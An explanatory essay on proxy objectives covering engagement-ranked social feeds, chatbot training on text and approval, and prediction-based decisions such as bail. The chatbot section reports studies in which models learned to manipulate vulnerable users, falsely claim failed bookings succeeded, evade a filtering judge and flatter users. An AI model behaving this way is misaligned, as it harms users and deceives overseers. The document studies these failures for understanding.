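A small change avoided much of the problem. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible scores, so the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more from their own side than the other feeds did. If a user wants 14 of 20 tweets, any ten of those 14 satisfy the user's stated wishes equally well, so the feed can show the ten least hostile. However, the analysis was exploratory and used only about twenty tweets per user. Engagement ranking had selected roughly half of them, so polite tweets from political opponents may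 have been scarce.

### Moving hostile posts down

Engineers can also keep the engagement ranking and push hostile posts lower. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 without the company's help (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). Their browser extension intercepted participants' feeds, and a language model checked each political post for eight features, including dislike of opponents, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The extension moved down any post with at least four of these features. Such posts had made up about 11% of participants' feeds, and the extension cut exposure to them by 91%.

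After a week, participants with the altered feed rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, participants who saw more hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American party hostility. The estimates are imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions.

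The evidence is mixed on whether a less hostile feed reduces engagement. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. The journal *Science* published a revised version in 2025. According to ScienceBlog's account of it, *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, participants with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. In the 2024 version, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, which casts some doubt on the idea that hostility itself attracts engagement.

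A team led by William Brady reduced hostility without judging each post. Their experiment, described in Northwestern University's *A Detox for Social Media*, assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats on the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds around the 2024 election. The engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The third feed limited the influence of a small number of extreme users, who wrote a disproportionate share of the toxic posts. People using it saw less contentious content than those using the engagement feed, and had a comparable or better overall experience.

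### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. In a simple version, a post's score is its approval rate on whichever side likes it less. A post that 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans like scores 20, while one that 50% of each group like scores 50. Ranking by average approval would put the first post ahead, 55 to 50.

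The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues in which 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts. Another 1,000 stated their beliefs on the same topics before and after reading three posts chosen by one of five rankings. Bridging, which favors posts approved by both sides, increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. Showing people posts that their own side had approved led to more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking, yet readers rated those posts more insightful. A company that asked users which feed they found most insightful might therefore choose the most divisive one.

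Bridging can also give a misleading picture of public opinion. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated social network. Engagement ranking led people to overestimate how often others post moral and emotional political content that favours their own side. A bridging algorithm showed people less of this content but led them to underestimate how common some of it was.

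Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings over six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds that participants saw on their computers. The final sample of 9,386 people included a control group with unaltered rankings. The alternatives were:

- promoting posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
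- promoting those posts and also demoting insults and outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value, which the researchers call Diverse Approval
- adding news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

Together, these rankings reduced an index of hostility between party supporters by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1-point change in Piccardi's experiment, but that experiment measured only feelings about the other party, while part of the 1.5 points came from people feeling cooler towards their own.

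Only two of the five rankings had a statistically significant effect on their own. One added news (0.044 standard deviations), and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage (0.042). Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to pure bridging, had no statistically significant effect. The study was too small to show that any ranking worked better than another.

The effects on time spent were also small. On average, the altered feeds reduced use by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but increased it by about 19 seconds on X. Diverse Approval, however, significantly reduced time on X. If the average gain on X is real, the company could have made its feed slightly less divisive and gained viewing time. Similarly, some of the face recognition designs in earlier experiments were both fairer and more accurate than the usual ones.

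Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on average and 0.068 with the added news. The ranking that most reduced hostility was also the one people liked least, although the differences between rankings are uncertain. The study found a small rise in general social trust, but no significant change in well-being, empathy for opponents, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

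Stray and colleagues expect such a ranking to have larger effects if a platform adopts it, because the platform could also change feeds on phones, which they could not, and because politicians and journalists might write differently if divisive posts stopped spreading. Their experiment could not test whether either change would increase the effects.

### Less hostile feeds, similar attitudes

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, note that this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but did not detectably affect their polarization or political attitudes. The result may differ from Piccardi's because a chronological feed changes the whole order of posts,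 while Piccardi and colleagues singled out hostile ones.

In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the company's engagement feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Neither switching the engagement feed on nor switching it off significantly changed hostility between parties. But people who moved from the chronological feed to the engagement feed used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect.

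The likely explanation is that the engagement feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Replacing a feed's ranking may therefore leave some of the old ranking's effects in place. A study that measured only party hostility would have missed the shift in policy views and found no political effect from X's ranking.

### Will companies accept lower engagement?

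The experiments suggest that a less hostile feed may reduce engagement only slightly, but a company that sells advertising still has a reason to prefer the feed that keeps people longest. In 2023 X offered its users a chronological feed but made the engagement feed the default, and 76% of the participants in Gauthier's study were using the default when they joined. Ranking by stated preferences also requires users' answers about what they want to see, which companies rarely have, while every visit produces more data on engagement.

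Even a change that a company presents as good for society can reward division. In 2018, under the title "Bringing People Closer Together", Facebook announced that it would give more weight to "deeper" engagement such as comments and reactions. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that posts about political opponents attracted especially many of both, particularly "angry" reactions. They suggest that the change may have helped hostile posts spread. Facebook had replaced one kind of engagement with another that was also a poor proxy for closeness.

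Some researchers are working on less divisive feeds without the large companies. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, several members of the team are building open-source ranking software that will let Bluesky users choose or create such feeds. But the people who seek out a less divisive feed may not be the ones whom hostile posts affect most.

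Regulators can make it more expensive to put engagement first. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, an EU law that makes platforms responsible for their effects on users. The Commission objected to features such as infinite scroll, which keeps loading new videos and could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok, which called the findings "categorically false", could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover.

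In July, the Commission issued similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc reports that Meta must disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk fines of up to $12 billion (*EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, 2026). The findings also covered notifications and personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026). In November, the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

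These cases are mainly about compulsive use, not political hostility. If a company disables infinite scroll but keeps its weights, people may stop scrolling sooner, but the insult will still appear above the explanation of the tax. Requiring a company to change its recommendations could affect the weights. The effect on divisiveness would depend on the new target. A feed that follows users' stated wishes could be less compulsive and still contain just as many attacks on the other side.

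## Can further training correct what chatbots learn from text and approval?

Chatbots learn mainly from text that people have written and from people's opinions of the chatbot's answers. Both are proxies for the helpful and honest assistant that developers usually want. A model that imitates text can learn the stereotypes in it, and a model that seeks approval can learn to flatter or manipulate. Developers try to correct these faults with more training, instructions and filters.

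### Imitation and approval

A chatbot begins as a language model that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is

loss = −Σ log P(next token | preceding text)

Suppose a sentence about a nurse continues with "she" 80% of the time in the training text and "he" 20% of the time. If the model gives "she" a probability of p, its average loss is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.8. A model that predicted the text perfectly would therefore reproduce its assumptions about nurses, and better predictions can't remove them.

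Developers next train the model on example answers to instructions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Then they train it on approval. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score r so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 60% of the time, the flattering answer's score has to be about 0.4 higher. The chatbot then learns to write answers that score well, so training would favour flattery even if the scores predicted people's preferences perfectly.

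### Prejudice that testers don't notice

Approval can correct some of what imitation teaches, because testers reject openly racist answers. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) examined whether approval also corrects unstated prejudice. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English (such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy"). Without mentioning race, they asked language models to describe the writer of each version, and compared the probabilities of words such as "lazy" and "intelligent". They also asked the models directly about African Americans.

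OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, but not its predecessor, GPT-3. The table gives ratings, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), for the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with the group or the dialect.

| | Asked about African Americans | Shown the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −0.22 | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | +1.05 | −1.03 |

Training on human feedback greatly improved what the models said when asked directly about African Americans, but it made only a small, statistically insignificant difference to how they judged speakers of African American English. GPT-3.5 called African Americans "brilliant" and "passionate", yet still associated the dialect with "lazy" and "dirty". In imaginary trials where a defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. Hofmann and colleagues suggest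 that developers filtered out and penalised open racism because they knew to look for it, but had no check for covert racism.

These models are now several generations old, and GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may have differed in other ways. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison between two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B that learned from the same text. Only one went through alignment, the later training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. When the researchers asked directly whether Black people and negative things go together, alignment cut the share of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. When they asked the models to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", alignment raised the share of biased matches from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with the 50% expected from random matching.

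The cause seems to be that the aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colours, so its training against racism had no effect. When Sun and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller Llama model to make it treat the words as races, biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. But this explanation also weakens the finding, because if the model treats the words as colours, matching "black" with "revolver" may not express anything about Black people. When the test used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of colour words, the aligned 70B model made biased matches only 38.5% of the time. The dialect experiment doesn't have this problem, because its sentences have no second meaning.

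### Are newer models less prejudiced?

Whether further training corrects this bias depends on the model and the test. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same paired tweets with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, and generally gave the dialect worse ratings. The gap grew when a model saw both versions side by side, as it might when ranking job applicants, and grew further when the prompt named the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues had found that models describe a group favorably when someone names it, but this did not extend to naming the group's dialect.

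None of those three is a leading model today. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test that hints at a person's group through associated characteristics, found almost no bias in three commercial models, including GPT-5-mini. However, its questions have correct answers that a model can find by reading carefully, unlike a request to rate someone's character from a tweet. Letting a model reason before it answers may also help. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) found that this reduced bias across fifteen stereotype topics, but only in some families of models.

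Targeted training has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give each dialect tweet the same ratings as its standard version. This narrowed the gap between the two versions on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but didn't reliably do so when it rated them side by side.

Approval training may add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored African American Language below standard English and were, on average, 4% less accurate on it. Training a chatbot on such scores would reward it for avoiding the dialect. Developers would have to fix the reward model before they could rely on it to correct the chatbot.

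### Editing a hiring model from the inside

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed nearly all of a measured bias from language models without retraining them. They asked the models to decide which job applicants to interview, using real CVs with only the names changed to suggest a different race or sex. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate was enough to prevent bias. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, despite the same instructions.

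The bias favoured Black and female applicants, the opposite of the dialect results. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description of its culture caused the bias, but the bias remained when they deleted that language. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. In 63 cases where changing the name changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

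Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it reads. They averaged these for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents race. As the model reads a CV, the edit replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the activation's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the averages are at 3 and −1, b is 1, and the edit moves every applicant to 1. The rest of the activation stays the same. (The researchers did the same for sex.)

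The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1 point. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, by 1.1 points for a third and by 3.7 points for a fourth.

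Editing the model's activations removes much of the information about race, which an instruction to ignore race leaves available. The method requires access to those activations, so Karvonen and Marks could use it only on open models, and an employer that rents a closed model can't use it. By contrast, Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making race more prominent. Their task was different, because a model has to recognise a racial stereotype before it can reject it, whereas a hiring model doesn't need information about an applicant's race.

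### Teams of medical models

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether several models discussing a case would correct each other's prejudices. The study used 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's stated race. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, and a final step combined their answers. Across five models and four ways of organising the discussion, the teams in all 20 combinations treated Black patients as more urgent than otherwise identical white patients.

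The differences were small, ranging from 0.02 to 0.07 of a level on a five-level urgency scale. A difference of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in twenty up by one level. Even so, a patient's place in the queue should not depend on a racial label, and moving one patient up can make another wait longer.

Instructing the final step to be fair made almost no difference to the racial gap, and neither did deleting every mention of race from its input. The team members had already turned the racial difference into ordinary urgency ratings, which the final step combined. Instructing every member to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

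Changes at the start worked better. The researchers gave the five members different versions of the same patient, including a Black version and a white one. When all the members could read each other's answers, the gap between those who had seen the Black and white versions shrank by 67–94%. When each member read only the answer before it, the gap remained or grew. A simpler solution was to delete race from the case before any member read it. This barely affected accuracy and makes the measured gap zero by definition, although the disparity could return if other details in a patient's record reveal their race. Wang and colleagues' description of the disparity as "relocated, never removed" therefore applies to reorganising the discussion, not to deleting race.

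### Learning to please

When a chatbot is trained on approval, the fault can lie in what people reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most situations, but it soon learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It also learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error and rewarded good news.

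The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. To see why so few were enough, suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. Of these, 90% would give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement and 30% to honest advice. Of the others, 20% would give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement and 80% to honest advice.

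| | Thumbs-up from 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| Honest advice to everyone | 790 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 214 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 802 |

A model that can identify susceptible users gets more reward by treating them differently, however rare they are. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the manipulative model from the original, because they rarely contained the cues that triggered the manipulation. The experiment shows that a model can learn to manipulate users from this kind of target, but not how often real users give feedback that rewards manipulation.

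Competition for an audience can have similar effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then trained them on the versions that simulated audiences preferred. The models became more persuasive, and real people also preferred one trained model's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models were instructed to be truthful. The largest increase was 189%, but from a low starting point, as one model's share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, which was the one exception.

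According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model had done well in OpenAI's tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

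### Changing the signal or adding to it

Fixes that changed the approval signal have generally worked better than fixes that left it unchanged. Only Williams and colleagues tried both kinds in the same experiment.

As a correction, the researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training but kept rewarding thumbs-up. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the therapy model was almost as harmful as before. But it did better on standard safety tests, so a developer might have concluded that the fix had worked. El and Zou's instructions to be truthful had a similar weakness, because the training still rewarded whatever won over the audience.

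Williams and colleagues used another model to judge each conversation and discard harmful ones before training, whatever rating the user had given. This often reduced harm more than adding safe examples did. In the booking test, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather. This was harder for the judge model to detect as harmful. In the therapy and political tests, the judge model caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. Filtering removed the most obvious ways of gaming the ratings, but the chatbot was still trained to earn high ratings.

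OpenAI used both kinds of fix within two days. On Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. It says this reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which it described as more balanced. The rollback removed the new reward but also the update's other changes, and OpenAI published no measurements separating their effects. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not report any results from doing so.

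Developers can also replace human ratings with an automated judge and choose what it rewards. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with judges that either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. The version trained with judges that emphasised these values wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to encourage agreement. When they picked values at random, the effect went in both directions. Careful instructions to the judge may therefore help, but this experiment suggests only a modest improvement.

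### Flattery from other sources

Changing the approval signal can't remove flattery that a model learned earlier. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure flattery in three open models at each stage of training. One model's score on a test of social flattery rose from 41% to 77% during supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 74% after preference training. Preference training increased flattery in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

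Imitation therefore seems to teach flattery as well as stereotypes, perhaps because many example answers are flattering. Yang and colleagues found that the datasets most strongly associated with flattery came from supervised fine-tuning, and concluded that developers should check the data at every stage. But their models were small and learned from fixed collections of preferred answers. GPT-4o's new reward came from live users and may have had a stronger effect.

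People's preferences don't always favour flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human judgements and found only a weak overall preference for agreeable answers, often strongest where the user was right. The collections differed sharply when users made false claims about moral or personal matters. In one, which recorded votes from visitors to a public website, people preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In another, which sampled people in five countries to study their values, they preferred the less agreeable answer 2 points more often. Developers can therefore make approval a better proxy by changing whom they ask and how.

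Flattery can also increase after training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, more than twice the effect of their change to the judges. A company could avoid some of this increase by giving the chatbot less personal information.

### How flattering are chatbots now?

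The best current models flatter very little in ordinary conversation. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far a chatbot's answers shift towards the user's opinion when the user offers no new evidence. Let v be the probability that the user seems to give a claim, and c the probability that the answer expresses. For each claim, the researchers fit

logit(c) = α + β × logit(v)

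where logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)). The Pander Score is the average of β over 349 claims, multiplied by 100. With a score of 20, a user whose apparent confidence rises from 50% to 88% would move an answer from 50% to about 60%.

In August 2026, the scores of leading models ranged from about 0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Every model scored higher when users gave it a task based on a doubtful claim instead of discussing the claim. On these tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 19, and the highest score among leading models was 70. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered to the user, so the models were not just cooperating harmlessly. A model can learn to disagree with a false belief in conversation and still act on it when asked to write a plan.

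Scores from different tests of flattery are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that rewording a user's statement as a question can substantially change how much flattery a test finds, and that many tests rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against human opinion.

Flattering advice may also do less damage than people expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions about topics such as investments, public policy and sharing money. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the option a person was already leaning towards than against it. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because it also gave them information they had lacked. A version made to be more flattering weakened this effect but didn't push people further apart than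 they would have been without advice.

Users also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, so a company that trained on their ratings would have had no reason to choose it. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their ordinary chatbot with 102 other models. It was about as flattering as the average, and they found no sign that models were becoming more flattering over time. OpenAI's trial users, however, had liked the flattering GPT-4o, and people who ask a chatbot about themselves may welcome more flattery than people deciding where to invest.

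## Is predicting what individuals will do the right objective?

When a target is a poor stand-in for an aim, the usual remedy is to choose a better target, such as illness instead of healthcare cost. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that deciding how to treat people by predicting their future is usually a mistake, whichever outcome the model predicts. They think anyone who wants to do it should first have to justify it.

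### The practice and the evidence against it

Wang and colleagues define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, then using the prediction to make a decision about that individual. An example is a college admitting the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades. Admitting everyone above a fixed test score does not count, because it uses no machine learning. Neither does using a model that imitates past admissions officers, because the model predicts nothing about the applicant's future. The imaginary welfare office is also technically outside the definition, since its model looks for errors already on the form, but several of the criticisms apply to it too.

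To find real cases, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, including the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the New York Times and data science competitions with prizes above $50,000. They found 47 possible applications and chose eight that were consequential, widespread, still in use and well enough documented to examine. These systems predict pretrial risk (COMPAS), child maltreatment, job performance, school dropout, loan repayment, suicide, medical need and life insurance risk. The researchers drew seven criticisms from more than 100 papers on such systems, according to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, their summary for general readers.

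They concluded that every criticism applied to every system. But they picked the systems for their importance, not at random, and their evidence is only partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of system and criticism. They say the evidence is limited mainly because companies disclose little and outsiders have published little research.

### Seven criticisms and what could answer them

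Some of the seven flaws are easier to fix than Wang and colleagues suggest. They argue that no design or engineering change can easily fix any of them.

Engineers often train a model on different people from those it will judge. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that American judges use before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to jail too many people. Local data could correct this, but collecting more data can't show how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

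The prediction target often differs from what the organisation cares about. Better data can sometimes close that gap, but this is harder in hiring. Developers there have used targets such as sales figures for sales staff, a year's retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors. An employer can count a salesperson's sales but seldom has a record of whether that person helps colleagues.

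People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and they can easily guess which answer will help them. Designers could drop such questions. A proposed score for allocating kidneys favoured patients who were expected to live longest after a transplant. People whose kidneys failed young would therefore have been more likely to get a transplant, which would have given patients less reason to look after their kidneys. Fixing this would require a different allocation rule.

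The criticism about unequal errors rests on the conflict between fairness measures, which better models can reduce but seldom remove. Human judges face the same conflict, so it is no reason to prefer a judge to a model. Wang and colleagues would prefer to change the circumstances, for example by helping defendants get to court instead of jailing those who seem likely to miss a hearing.

People also need a way to challenge decisions. A simpler model is easier to explain, but people must also be able to see their data and have someone review the result. A fault in the child protection tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, once produced wrong scores, and families could not correct them because they did not know the scores existed. An agency can solve this only by changing its process and paying for reviews, which uses up some of the money it hoped to save.

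The remaining two criticisms are the hardest to answer with engineering. Many events in people's lives are difficult to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades from detailed surveys of families. Machine learning did about as well as simple models with a few well-chosen variables. Later interviews with the families revealed important facts that the surveys had missed, and a more powerful model would not have had those facts either. Where predictions are this poor, Wang and colleagues suggest holding a lottery among qualified applicants or using broad public categories. American states used such categories for the first COVID-19 vaccines, giving priority to healthcare workers and older people.

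Finally, a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because it does not show what effect the decision will have. For example, setting higher bail for a defendant who seems likely to reoffend can itself make reoffending more likely. An organisation can learn the effects of its actions from experiments, or from past records combined with strong assumptions, but it then has to train its model to estimate those effects rather than to predict what individuals will do.

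### Are judges any better?

Many of these criticisms apply equally to human experts, who also predict badly and rarely explain themselves fully. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews about a century of comparisons between experts and statistical rules. In one collection of 136 predictions, the rules were ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of cases and roughly level in 48%, while the experts were clearly ahead in less than 6%. Recht adds that the scoring method almost guarantees this result. Judging predictions by their average success makes a rule fitted to past averages close to the best possible method, and it gives experts little credit for noticing something unusual about one person.

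The strongest case for prediction comes from bail. Judges in the United States decide millions of times a year whether to jail defendants until trial, and the decision depends on what each defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated letting an algorithm make these decisions. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or the share in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

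The researchers could not see what jailed defendants would have done if released. One workaround relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80 of 100 similar defendants. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can have the algorithm choose ten of them to jail, then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the 80 the stricter judge released.

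These results weaken the presumption against prediction. Wang and colleagues accept that a predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. The usual alternative here is a judge's own prediction, and a model can be quite inaccurate and still rank defendants better than judges do.

Bail also suits prediction better than most decisions. An earlier paper by Kleinberg and others compared such problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. An umbrella works whenever it rains, and carrying one does not change the weather, so a forecast is all we need. Jail prevents almost anyone from committing crimes outside it, so a court does not have to work out whom jail would stop. Wang and colleagues, however, say they have never found a real problem that needs only a forecast. They note that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed hearings, which a court may overlook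 if it only asks who is likely to miss one.

They also dispute the earlier paper's main example, giving fewer hip and knee replacements to patients likely to die within a year. Reallocating the riskiest tenth of operations would avoid 10,512 futile ones but postpone 38,533 for patients who would have survived.

### What the bail simulation leaves out

The simulation's main figures cover crime and jailing, but not the jobs that defendants lose in jail or any crimes they commit later because jail disrupted their lives. The figures are also based on recorded crime, which may reflect where police look for it. Kleinberg and colleagues recognise that judges may care about more than the outcome an algorithm predicts, so they examined violent crime and racial disparities separately.

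Real courts also let judges decide what to do with a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from the first randomised trial of giving judges the Public Safety Assessment, and found that the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. It also found some signs that judges who saw the score became more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards men it classed as risky. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that where judges and the assessment disagreed, the assessment tended to be harsher. Judges who followed it more closely could therefore have made stricter decisions, although the algorithm in the simulation could have been used to jail fewer people.

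Pretrial jailing fell sharply in New Jersey after the state introduced risk scores in 2017. But Liu and colleagues warn that the effect of such scores is hard to separate from that of the wider reforms that often accompany them.

Even a court that ranks defendants well has to decide how many to jail. Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, start from the principle in American law that detention must prevent more harm than it causes. If p is the chance that a defendant would commit a certain crime during the period in question, detention is justified only when

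p × (harm of the crime) > (harm of the time in jail)

In one survey, people were asked how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of various crimes. The median answer was one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery and a month for an aggravated assault. By those figures, a month in jail is justified only if the defendant is practically certain to commit a crime at least as bad as an aggravated assault. In a study of COMPAS, even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one of these offences.

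The survey asked people to imagine experiences that many had never had, although those who had been in jail or been victims of crime gave similar answers. Rearrest data also miss some offences. But if the true rate of violent offending were twice as high as the rearrest data suggest, a court would still have to jail 20 people for a month to prevent one offence. At the measured rate, the conclusion would be reversed only if the median respondent were overestimating the relative harm of jail by a factor of 40.

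A perfect model would answer this objection, because courts could jail only those who were about to commit serious crimes, though some people would still object to jailing anyone for something they had not yet done. No existing tool is close to perfect, but the simulation is still useful for deciding whom to release first. Jailing 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime would be a large gain by Stevenson and Mayson's standard, but it would leave more than half of current detentions in place, and they would consider most of those unjustified.

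### Who is at risk, and who would benefit?

When an organisation offers help, the people most at risk may not be those whom the help would benefit most. For an individual with characteristics X, let Y(0) be the outcome without help and Y(1) the outcome with it. Liu and colleagues contrast two quantities that an organisation could use to choose people:

risk = E[Y(0) | X]

benefit = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

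Here E means the expected value. If Y is a bad outcome, such as dropping out of school, help is beneficial when the second quantity is negative.

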